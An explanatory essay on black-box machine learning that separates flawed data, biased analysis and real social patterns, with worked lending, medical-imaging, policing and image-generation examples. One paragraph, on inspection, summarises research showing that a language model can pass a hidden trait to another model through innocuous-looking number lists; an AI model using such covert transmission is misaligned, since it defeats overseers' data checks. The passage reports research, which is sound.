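# The black box problem in machine learning: telling bias in data from bias in interpretation

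## What a black box model is, and three explanations for a surprising pattern

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. To build a program that spots risky loans or tumours on scans, engineers collect past cases with their outcomes and use an algorithm to fit a formula to them, rather than writing out the rules themselves. The fitted formula is the model. Lenders, hospitals, employers and courts use such models to make or inform decisions. A model is a black box, or opaque, when people can observe its outputs but can't follow how it reaches them.

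Opacity matters most when a model produces a result nobody expected. Say a lender's model gives high risk scores to people from one part of town. The records behind the scores may be wrong. The records may be fine, but the lender has drawn a bad conclusion from them. Or people there may really default more often. Each explanation calls for a different response, but the scores can look the same in all three cases.

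### From examples to a model

Most models in practical use come from supervised learning, which Zachary Lipton describes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. An algorithm takes a large collection of inputs, each paired with a recorded output called the target, or label, and returns a model that can predict the output for a new input. For a lender, the input might be everything on the application form, and the target might be whether the borrower defaulted.

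The model starts as a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which usually have random initial values. The formula gives a prediction for each training example, and a loss function measures how far that prediction is from the recorded target. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, write the aim as minimizing E[J(f(x), y)], where f is the model, x the input, y the recorded target, J the loss, and E the average over the training data. For a neural network, the algorithm calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the average loss, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The procedure makes no reference to reasons, and y is whatever value someone recorded.

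Engineers hold back part of the data as a test set and measure the finished model on it. A common measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one borrower at random who defaulted and one who repaid: the AUC is the chance that the model gives the defaulter the higher risk score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. (The curve in question plots the share of defaulters that the model catches against the share of good borrowers that it wrongly flags, as the lender moves the cut-off score.)

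A high test score shows that the model predicts the records well, but not what it relies on to do so. Lipton imagines a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier trained on it might label every orange object a basketball, and it would also do well on the held-back photographs, since they come from the same collection. The feature a model relies on is its cue, which here is the colour orange. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it predicts the target in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task.

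### Why nobody can read a large network

A regression table lists each input with one number, its coefficient, so a reader can see that late payments raise the risk score and a long job history lowers it. A neural network has no single coefficient for each input. Suppose a small one passes 1,000 numbers to a layer of 1,000 units. Each unit multiplies every input by a separate weight, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. This layer alone has a million weights, and the next layer does the same thing to its outputs. Each weight in the second layer multiplies a mixture of all 1,000 inputs rather than a single one such as income or age, and its effect on the final score depends on which units are above zero for that applicant. An engineer can print every weight and check all the arithmetic without finding a rule like "late payments raise the score".

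By Lipton's strictest standard, a model is transparent if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. Large networks fail this standard, as do regressions with thousands of terms and very deep decision trees, which might be harder to follow than a compact network. A short regression table passes but can still mislead. In one of Lipton's examples, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk is positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get the vaccine.

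Complexity is only one reason why people can't follow a model. In her 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes it from secrecy, where a company or government keeps the workings to itself, and from lack of expertise, since publishing the code does little for the many people who can't read it. Disclosure can solve the problem of secrecy, and an applicant who lacks the expertise can in principle get help from someone who has it. Neither remedy helps when a network is so complex that even its builders don't know what it has learned. Müller (2020) writes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that with machine learning, even the expert will typically not know how the system found a pattern, or what the pattern is.

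Beisbart (2026) reports in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that computer scientists still struggle to understand why AI systems produce certain outputs and why some models do so well on new data. In a book chapter from the same year, Beisbart (2026) argues that this opacity has several partial causes, including a lack of informative higher-level descriptions of the models. This is like knowing the position and speed of every molecule in a room but having no concept of temperature. Researchers disagree about how much of a network still lacks such a description. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire now holds that most individual units in networks are readable, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks this stretches the word "readable" too far.

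### What "bias" can mean

"Bias", like "black box", needs careful use. Müller lists three meanings: a person's prejudice against a group, a quirk of human thinking such as the habit of reading new information as confirmation of old beliefs, and a systematic error in data. "Biased data" is itself ambiguous, and in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) distinguish two senses. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is, because the sample is unrepresentative or the measurements are off. Societal bias means that the data record objectionable social structures, which can happen even if every entry is accurate. They suggest that perfectly measured crime data would be free of statistical bias but could still have societal bias, because crime rates reflect, among other things, how a society defines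 crime. Two people can therefore agree on every fact in a dataset and still disagree about whether it is biased.

Suresh and Guttag think the phrase "biased data" covers too much to help anyone fix a problem, and they illustrate this with a story. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects many more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague has a model that predicts how suitable job candidates are, trained on ratings by human assessors, and it rarely picks women. He also gathers many more samples of women, but nothing changes. The detector had too few examples, whereas the hiring model was trained on ratings that were a poor measure of actual ability, and more ratings from the same source had the same bias.

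Explanations for a surprising pattern differ in where the fault lies, if there is one. One is flawed data, meaning records that misrepresent the world because of faulty measurement, selection or collection. Mitchell and colleagues give an example from lending, where some measures of past repayment count only loans from formal banking institutions. Immigrant communities have, at least historically, made more use of informal loans, so the records understate how much those communities have paid back.

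Biased analysis is a wrong conclusion that comes from the analyst's choice of target, comparison, model or story, and not from errors in the records. An arrest record can be perfectly accurate as a record of arrests. An analyst who treats it as a record of crimes has made a mistake that no amount of checking the entries will reveal. (Suresh and Guttag put poor stand-ins and noisy measurements together under "measurement bias". Keeping them apart has a practical point, since the repair is a new target in one case and better records in the other.)

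A social regularity is a pattern that exists in society and is recorded correctly, whether or not it is just. Suresh and Guttag note that women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would match that share. They would leave it to the various people with a stake in the results, including those the results might harm, to judge whether the search should match it.

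In practice, more than one of these explanations will often be true at once, but it is easier to see how they differ when only one is true.

### One table, three worlds

A hypothetical lender has had 500 applicants from district A and 500 from district B, and has lent to all of them. Real lenders reject some applicants and never learn whether they would have repaid, a problem that Mitchell and colleagues discuss as "selective labels" and that this example leaves out. The records show 50 defaults in A, or 10%, and 100 in B, or 20%. The gap is about four and a half times its standard error, so luck is a poor explanation. There are three better explanations.

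In World 1, 100 borrowers in each district really defaulted, and A's branch recorded only half of them. The data are flawed.

In World 2, "default" in the table means the branch sent the account to a collection agency. B's branch does this after one month of missed payments and A's branch after three. Every entry is correct. Suppose 50 borrowers in each district never pay the money back, so the lender's real losses are equal, and the other 50 accounts in B belong to people who fell behind and then caught up. Here the analysis is biased because the analyst took "sent to collections" to mean "lost money". Social scientists would say the target lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't capture what it is supposed to measure.

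In World 3 the rates really differ, with 50 borrowers in A and 100 in B failing to repay. This difference is a social regularity, but living in B may not cause anyone to default. Low income may lead people to B's cheaper rents and also make loans harder to repay. Income would then be a confounder, a third factor that links the cue and the outcome by affecting both.

| | Real failures to repay, A | Real failures to repay, B | Recorded defaults, A | Recorded defaults, B |
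|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1: missing records | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| World 2: early collections | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| World 3: real difference | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

The lender has only the two columns on the right. It fits a logistic regression, a standard and fully readable model for yes-or-no outcomes, with the district as the only input:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁D

Here p is the predicted probability of default, and D is 1 for district B and 0 for district A. The odds of default are 50 to 450, or 1/9, in A and 100 to 400, or 1/4, in B. The odds in B are therefore 2.25 times those in A, so b₁ = ln(2.25), about 0.81, and b₀ = ln(1/9), about −2.20. These two numbers make up the entire model, and they depend only on the table, which is the same in all three worlds. Someone who reads the whole model therefore still can't tell which world the lender is in.

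Testing the model on held-back records from the same branches doesn't help, because the AUC is about 0.60 in every world. If a recorded defaulter and a recorded non-defaulter are drawn at random, there is a 0.35 probability that the defaulter comes from B and the other person from A, in which case the model ranks them correctly. There is a 0.49 probability that they come from the same district and tie. The AUC is 0.35 plus half of 0.49. If the lender could test the scores against real failures to repay, the AUC would drop to 0.5 in Worlds 1 and 2, no better than guessing, and stay at 0.60 only in World 3. But the lender can't compute that from the columns it has. A larger sample wouldn't help either. With 50,000 borrowers in each district and the same branch habits, the coefficient would still be 0.81, with a smaller margin of error.

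Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, provide terms for describing the missing columns. The construct space contains the features on which decision-makers would like to base a decision, such as a borrower's real ability to repay. The observed space contains the features that were actually measured. Relating the two spaces requires an assumption, and two are common. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are essentially accurate, which puts the lender in World 3. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike in the construct space, so the gap must have arisen in the measuring, as it does in Worlds 1 and 2. Friedler and colleagues treat both as axioms because nobody can observe the construct space.

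Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, apply the point to reoffending. If police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, the recorded rate of reoffending will be inaccurate, and because the true rate usually can't be measured, nobody knows whether the groups actually differ. The choice of assumption also affects what counts as bias. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a difference between groups is "historical bias" only if one has already assumed that, in principle, the groups shouldn't differ.

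This seems right for reoffending, but it is too pessimistic for the lender, because repayment leaves traces outside the table, in bank statements and in the branch's own files. In World 1, 50 of the 450 accounts in A without a recorded default really did default, so an auditor who checked 100 of those files at random would expect to find about 11 defaults. In World 3 the auditor would find none. The auditor can't test the assumption from the table alone, but might be able to test it in an afternoon at A's branch.

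### The cue question and the source question

So far we have known what the model uses, because the district was its only input. Now suppose the lender deletes the district column, perhaps for fairness, and trains a neural network on the box where applicants explain in their own words what the loan is for. People in B mention the number 14 bus, the cannery, and a certain church hall. No single phrase names the district, but together they reveal it, and training to reduce the loss will tend to produce weights that use them. If the text reveals the district completely and contains nothing else useful, a well-trained network will end up with the same scores as before, 10% for people from A and 20% for people from B. The lender's staff can see that some applicants score twice as high as others, but none of them knows that the district has anything to do with it.

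Two questions are now open. The cue question is which feature of the input the model uses, and the source question is why that feature goes together with the outcome in the data. With the regression, only the source question was open.

A researcher who examines the inside of the network, by whatever method, is working on the cue question. With some skill and luck, the researcher finds that the scores follow mentions of local places, and that these stand for the district. This finding does not help answer the source question. Training produces a network from a table and some random starting numbers, and the same table and starting numbers give the same weights in all three worlds, so any measurement on the network gives the same result in each. A finding changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other, and here it is equally likely under all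 three. Different starting numbers may well give a different network, and quite different models can fit one table about equally well (statisticians call the collection of them the Rashomon set), but that collection is also the same in every world.

The lender's three worlds are a toy example. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proved a sharper result of the same kind that also affects the cue question. They describe two situations. In the first, group membership and a separate feature, such as an applicant's financial activity, are both correlated with the outcome. The best possible score adds the two together, so it raises or lowers people's scores by group. In the second, the groups differ in wealth, and repayment depends on wealth alone. The best score is then wealth, and it doesn't use group membership. Most people would judge these scores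 very differently. But Hardt, Price and Srebro chose the distributions so that each combination of outcome, group and best score is equally common in both situations. Any test that uses only those three quantities must therefore give the same result for the score that profiles people by group and the one that uses wealth.

Giving the tester the input features as well doesn't help much. In their construction, the wealth figure equals the group marker plus the other feature, so the joint frequencies fit either explanation. Choosing between them requires knowing what the columns mean or making assumptions about what causes what. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) cite this construction as part of their case that fairness criteria based only on such frequencies are insufficient.

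Opening a model can still help. A lender that doesn't know which cue the network relies on has little idea which records to check. Once it knows the cue is the district, it can ask both branches when they record a default. What people already know about a cue can also favour one explanation. If the network had relied on a reference code that B's staff enter only for accounts already on their way to collections, nobody would have taken the pattern for a fact about borrowers. But drawing that conclusion requires knowing what the code is for, and the network's weights don't contain that information.

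A lender could also start with the data instead of the model. Checking all 1,000 outcomes against bank statements would reveal A's missing defaults, or B's early collections, without opening the model or learning that the cue was the district. This is tedious but feasible for 1,000 accounts, whereas with several million someone has to decide which to check first.

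## The view that the data are at fault

When a model produces a surprising pattern, there is good reason to check the data before believing it. Training favours any cue that predicts the recorded target, including one that is only an artefact of data collection. In medical imaging, researchers have repeatedly traced high scores to faults of this kind.

### Why training settles on the easy cue

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart by shape (as the researchers intended), by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned position, and when the researchers put the stars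 and moons in other places, it did no better than guessing.

All of these rules fit the training pictures, so the loss function did not favor shape. Which rule a network learns depends partly on how quickly each cue lowers the loss. Suppose two cues predict the target equally well, but one reaches the network as numbers four times as large. A small change to that cue's weight moves the prediction four times as far, and for the same reason the algorithm changes that weight four times as much. At the start of training, the prediction's dependence on the larger cue therefore grows 16 times as fast. Soon the network gets most of the training examples right by using that cue. The algorithm adjusts the weights in response to errors, and the remaining errors are small, so the other cue may never gain much weight.

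In a simple linear model this head start largely fades with enough training, but in a network with hidden layers it can last. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it. They generated data in which one cue matched the label 90% of the time, while a second was less reliable but more available. Linear models weighed the two roughly as an ideal classifier would. Networks with a single hidden layer of nonlinear units relied too much on the more available cue, and deeper networks relied on it even more. If the difference in availability was large enough, networks preferred the less reliable cue. ResNet-18, a standard image network, also relied more on the colour of a large circle than on that of a small square,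 even when the square's colour predicted the label better.

A flaw in the data can be a cue that a model picks up very easily. Some hospitals put a metal token on the patient before taking an X-ray. The token looks much the same in every image, while pneumonia varies in appearance.

### A test set with the same flaw

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 scans, half of them from sick patients, and a technician's mark appears on 450 of the sick patients' scans and 50 of the healthy patients' scans. An engineer sets aside a random fifth of the scans for testing. This test set will contain about 100 scans from sick patients, about 90 of them marked, and about 100 from healthy patients, about 10 of them marked. A model that looks only for the mark will be right about 90% of the time on both the training scans and the test scans. The test shows that the model hasn't just memorised its training scans, but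 not that it has learned anything about the disease.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) created this situation on purpose. They took ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, assigned each class of object one of 22 image compression settings, and varied how often a photograph got its class's setting rather than a random one. People would hardly notice the difference. The more closely compression followed class, the better the trained networks did on test photographs compressed in the same way, but once the link was strong, they did worse on the original test photographs.

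More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, and Geirhos and colleagues think this is true in general. They argue that large real-world datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided eating refried beans, and whether the patient avoided drinking beer. The more than 25,000 images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a collection funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that the ResNet18 networks achieved an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, where guessing would get 0.5.

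According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the researchers think the networks predicted diet from other information in the images, not from the knees themselves or by luck. They showed that networks could also predict which clinic had taken an X-ray, who had made the machine, the year the image was taken, and the patient's sex and race. In an earlier paper on the same collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) had identified the clinic with over 95% accuracy and found that patients and their outcomes differed significantly between clinics.

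A made-up example with two clinics of equal size shows how this could produce the result for beans. If 63% of patients avoid refried beans at one clinic and 37% do at the other, a network that recognises only the clinic will have an AUC of exactly 0.63. It could have this AUC even if every answer on the diet questionnaire were true and every X-ray showed the knee clearly. The fault would lie in the collection, because each clinic's equipment leaves traces in its images that link them to local eating habits.

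The team tried to remove these cues, but when they took out variables such as the manufacturer or the site, the networks still picked up other patterns. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, from the team's own institution, describes the attempts as only marginally successful. Hill says there that a model prevented from learning one element "will instead learn another it previously ignored". This may not always happen, since Stojnić and colleagues found that making networks less sensitive to compression also made them less sensitive to other traces, such as those left by resizing or by the camera.

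The knee study acknowledges that a network's ability to learn the year of an X-ray doesn't prove that another network used the year to predict beer drinking. The study shows that the images contain many possible shortcuts, but not which of them produced the AUC of 0.73. Readers accept that some shortcut did because the idea that a knee X-ray could reveal beer drinking is absurd. If the networks had predicted heart disease with the same AUC, many people might have taken the result for a discovery.

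### Two earlier studies of chest X-rays

Researchers had already traced shortcuts more closely in chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 images from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the NIH's hospital. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from them, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

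To test whether the difference in rates was responsible, they built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only each hospital's pneumonia rate. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the two hospitals it was trained on. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the network scored higher on the training hospitals' images but did not improve on Indiana's.

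During the pandemic, many teams took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on data like these and found that the networks lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals. They also swapped the small markers that show left and right between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and they changed more than when random patches of the same size were swapped.

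### Outcomes that nobody sees

Shortcuts like these depend on something extra in the data, but data can also mislead because of what is missing. The lender with two districts avoided the problem of selective labels by lending to everyone. Most lenders turn some applicants away and never learn whether they would have repaid. Courts have the same problem, since they learn whether defendants reoffend before trial only if a judge releases them. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new way of making decisions come from decisions made the old way.

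Suppose a loan officer sees 200 applicants with regular incomes and 200 with irregular ones. She approves nearly everyone with a regular income. Of those with irregular incomes, she approves only the 40 who persuade her in an interview that they have savings, and she doesn't record the savings.

| Income | Approved | Defaults among approved | Rejected | Would have defaulted if approved | Default rate if all were approved |
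|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 180 | 18 (10%) | 20 | 8 | 13% |
| Irregular | 40 | 4 (10%) | 160 | 64 | 34% |

The lender has no record of whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. A model trained on its loans will predict that people with irregular incomes are no riskier than anyone else, and tests on past loans held back from training will confirm this. If the lender then replaces the officer with the model and approves everyone, a third of the borrowers with irregular incomes will default.

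Real evaluations have the same weakness. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites evidence that testing lending models on approved applicants systematically misrepresents how accurate and fair the models would be for all applicants. Retraining on newly accepted cases can also fail. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only one type of person, all with the same outcome. The accepted cases provide no evidence against the model, and retraining pushes it to the most extreme setting available.

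### Arrests and crimes

Records can also measure the same behaviour differently in different groups. An analyst chooses to use arrests as a measure of crime, but how well arrests track crime depends on where the police are. For example, two neighbourhoods, North and South, might each have 1,000 residents, of whom 100 commit the same offence. If South has twice as many patrols, the police might arrest 40 people there and 20 in North. A model trained on those arrests would give people in South a risk of 4% and people in North 2%, although the true figure in both places is 10%.

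More information can make this worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that investigators should give an algorithm all the data they have, since it will discard whatever doesn't help. Here the neighbourhood helps to predict arrests, so the algorithm will keep it. Without the neighbourhood, the model would give everyone a risk of 3%, which is too low but at least the same for both neighbourhoods.

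The error can then grow if the police use the predictions. Suppose a department has ten patrols, each of which records five offences a month wherever it goes. It starts with six patrols in South and four in North, so it records 30 offences in South and 20 in North. Each month it moves one patrol to the district with more recorded crime. It records 35 and 15 offences in the second month, and 50 and 0 by the fifth, although the amount of crime in each district has not changed. Dividing recorded offences by patrols would have revealed the mistake in the first month, since the result is five in both districts. By the fifth month North has no patrols, so its rate cannot be calculated.

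Ensign and Friedler (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use a mathematical model to prove why such loops occur. They found that crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but don't remove it, and they show how to adjust the inputs so that the system can learn the true crime rate. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac on PredPol, a widely used policing program. PredPol predicted that predominantly Black neighbourhoods would be crime hotspots. Extra police there make extra arrests, which seem to confirm the prediction and then become training data.

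### Do current models still take shortcuts?

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, still rely on misleading cues even though they learn from far more varied data than any hospital has. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o got wrong. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that a misleading cue might explain, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. For each error, the team generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse with the cue.

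All 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing on the original 124 pictures. Those scores are less bad than they seem, because the pictures came from one model's mistakes. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test. The best model on those, o4-mini, got 51% right, compared with 82% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

Extra training on the generated pictures raised the score of one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 35% to 78% on kinds of cue it hadn't trained on, but lowered its score on ordinary questions from 81% to 67%. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of models' normal performance may come from shortcuts. But the model might also have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which would raise its score on trick pictures and lower it on ordinary ones.

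Better models don't necessarily rely less on such cues. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) found that some newer models outperformed older ones on general tests but could be markedly more susceptible to spurious correlations. *CueClash* (Dan, November 2026) reported results for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. One question was whether a cube could pass between two other objects. The cube was narrower than the gap but looked wider in the picture because it was closer to the camera, and all three models said it wouldn't fit. Across five kinds of question, the models were 18 to 37 points less accurate when the flat picture was misleading. The difference was 7 to 29 points after excluding two kinds of question whose misleading cases were also hard for other reasons. These figures are for low reasoning effort. On the questions about fitting through gaps, more effort reduced the difference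 for Claude and GPT-5.5 but didn't eliminate it.

The models could reason about the layout when given the objects' coordinates and a definition of each relation, getting 99% to 100% right. When Dan placed objects at random, the picture cues for four of the five relations gave the right answer in 82% to 99% of cases. A model can learn to rely on cues that are usually right from accurate photographs, so evidence of a shortcut isn't by itself evidence of bad data.

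### What an inspection can miss

Analysts can look for suspicious links in the data, for example by comparing disease rates across types of scanner, but only if someone recorded which scanner was used. Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, cite a review of 23 collections of chest X-rays, of which two reported patients' race or ethnicity and one reported their insurance status. Of 151 AI imaging products that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by November 2021, only 5% reported machine specifications. Analysts can't adjust for an unrecorded confounder, and looking at the images may not reveal it, since people can't see many of the traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied.

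Data can look unrelated to what a model learns from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they call subliminal learning. They gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists became fonder of owls too, even though the lists contained no references to owls that a check could have removed. The effect was largely limited to cases where both models had started out as the same model.

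### When "the data are biased" explains too much

Hidden flaws are a reason for caution, but they also make the complaint about biased data hard to refute. Every large dataset has some defect, so anyone who dislikes a result can point to one. People who like a result have less reason to look for defects, even in the same records. As with the lender's two districts, the records alone often can't settle the dispute. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the same point about medical data.

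Blaming the data is useful when the critic names a flaw and states what else should be true if that flaw is to blame. Zech and colleagues suspected that the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals was the problem, so they made the rates equal and checked whether the model still did worse at other hospitals. The size of the flaw matters too. Suppose the auditor finds that the lender's district A branch failed to record five defaults. Correcting the records raises A's default rate only from 10% to 11%, still well below B's 20%.

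A specific charge against the data can also turn out to be wrong. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate COVID-19 X-rays from the others, the shortcut is present in the data. The tests found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may have other flaws, but a critic would have to identify one before dismissing a result based on them.

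## The view that the analysis is at fault

Accurate records can still lead to a false conclusion, as when the lender's analyst took "sent to collections" to mean "lost money". Analysts go wrong with good data in three main ways: they choose a target that doesn't measure what they claim, they compare things that aren't alike, or they give a real pattern an explanation that doesn't follow from it. Researchers have examined a case of each: a model that picked hospital patients for extra care, an image generator, and a network that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs.

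### Targets that stand in for something else

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach borrow the word "construct" from social science for things that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness, or the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Analysts have to infer constructs from observable data, which always involves assumptions. For instance, measuring socioeconomic status by income ranks a wealthy artist with a low income too low.

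Some measures fail because they are inconsistent. Many American school districts rate teachers with "value-added" models, which use changes in students' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the score lacks reliability. Other measures are consistent but wrong, like a bathroom scale that always adds five kilos. These lack construct validity, as the lender's target did. Averaging many readings reduces random errors but doesn't remove a constant error.

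Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. The measurements should look plausible (face validity) and cover everything that belongs to the construct and nothing that doesn't (content validity). They should agree with other, validated measures of the construct (convergent validity), and they should track a different construct no more closely than the two constructs are related (discriminant validity). They should help predict other things connected with the construct (predictive validity) and fit well-supported hypotheses about it (hypothesis validity). The last aspect is what happens when people act on the measurements (consequential validity).

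A model's test score measures almost none of this. Agreement between models isn't much better evidence. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two models that both use arrests to stand for crimes will share the same error and tend to agree. Software can't choose the target either. Radford and Joseph (2020), in *Theory In, Theory Out*, know of no technical tool that could determine whether votes or tweets are the better measure of being liberal or conservative. The answer depends on what "liberal" and "conservative" mean. The problem also affects newer kinds of measurement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine language models that judge other systems' output.

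### Health costs and health needs

American health systems run programs that give extra help to patients with complex health problems. The patients who need the most care should benefit the most, but need cannot be measured directly. Many health systems therefore use costs, which are already in their billing records, and choose patients using a model that predicts future costs from past costs.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used commercial model of this kind. They found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Less money is spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so a model that predicts costs gives them lower scores.

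Suppose care costs $1,000 a year per chronic illness for patients who can easily get to a doctor, and $600 for patients who can't and so miss some appointments. The program enrols everyone with a predicted cost of at least $3,000. Even if the model predicts every patient's costs exactly, patients with easy access will qualify with three illnesses, while the others will need five.

In the real case, 17.7% of the patients the model selected were Black. Jacobs and Wallach treat this as a failure of discriminant validity, because Black Americans have much worse health on average and one might have expected the scores to favor Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the bias reduced the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half. According to the study cited in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, the Black share of those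 selected would have risen to 46.5% without the bias.

*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* instead draws the lesson that training data can be a source of bias. This is true in that unequal access to care had shaped the costs. But the costs were real, and a hospital could have used the same model to plan next year's budget without making any mistake. Two of the explanations apply at once, because the spending gap was a social regularity and the analysis was biased in treating spending as need.

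The solution is therefore to change the algorithm's target rather than improve the billing records. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm whose predictions were much fairer and more accurate. The article also notes that the findings come from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. However, anyone with a measure of health that doesn't depend on spending can easily repeat the test.

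### Comparing unlike captions

An analyst with a suitable measure can still use it to compare two things that differ in more than one way. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examines whether Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written prompts, exaggerates the links between gender and occupation in its training data. That data is a large public collection of captioned pictures from the web.

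They chose 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 pictures for each combination. For comparison they drew 500 training pictures per occupation from those whose captions named it. A separate model classified the faces as male or female, and the team left out the uncertain cases. They then calculated amplification as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

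where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% of those that Stable Diffusion generated. A is then 40 − 25, or 15 points. Averaged over all the occupations and prompts, it was 12.57 points. The program seemed to be making stereotypes a good deal worse.

But the researchers' prompts never mentioned gender, while people who write captions tend to mention it when it is unusual for the job. Among the training pictures of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a caption that specified gender, compared with 30% of those showing men.

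This alone can look like amplification. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures of mechanics show women. At the caption rates above, the captions that don't mention gender belong to pictures of 32 women and 630 men, so women make up about 5% of that group. A program that reproduced this group exactly when asked for a "mechanic" would draw women about 5% of the time. An analyst who compared this with the 10% in the whole collection would wrongly conclude that the program had halved the share of women.

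Captions and prompts differed in other ways too. Training captions with the word "president" included the heads of a business association and a basketball team's operations, while the program, given only the word, usually drew a national leader. Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison fairer in stages:

| What they compared | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Prompts with any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
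| Prompts with captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Prompts with the captions most similar to them | 6.76 |
| Prompts with the most similar captions, excluding any that mention gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions with themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, using only captions that don't mention gender | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure slightly understates how much the program amplifies bias. Many of those captions state the person's gender, and the program produced the stated gender 98% of the time, so it had little room to add bias of its own. The 2.05 figure better reflects what the program does when it has to choose the gender, and it is 84% lower than the original figure. Some amplification remains unexplained. With the prompt "A portrait photo of", it was still 8.72 points after the team matched the captions and removed those that mention gender.

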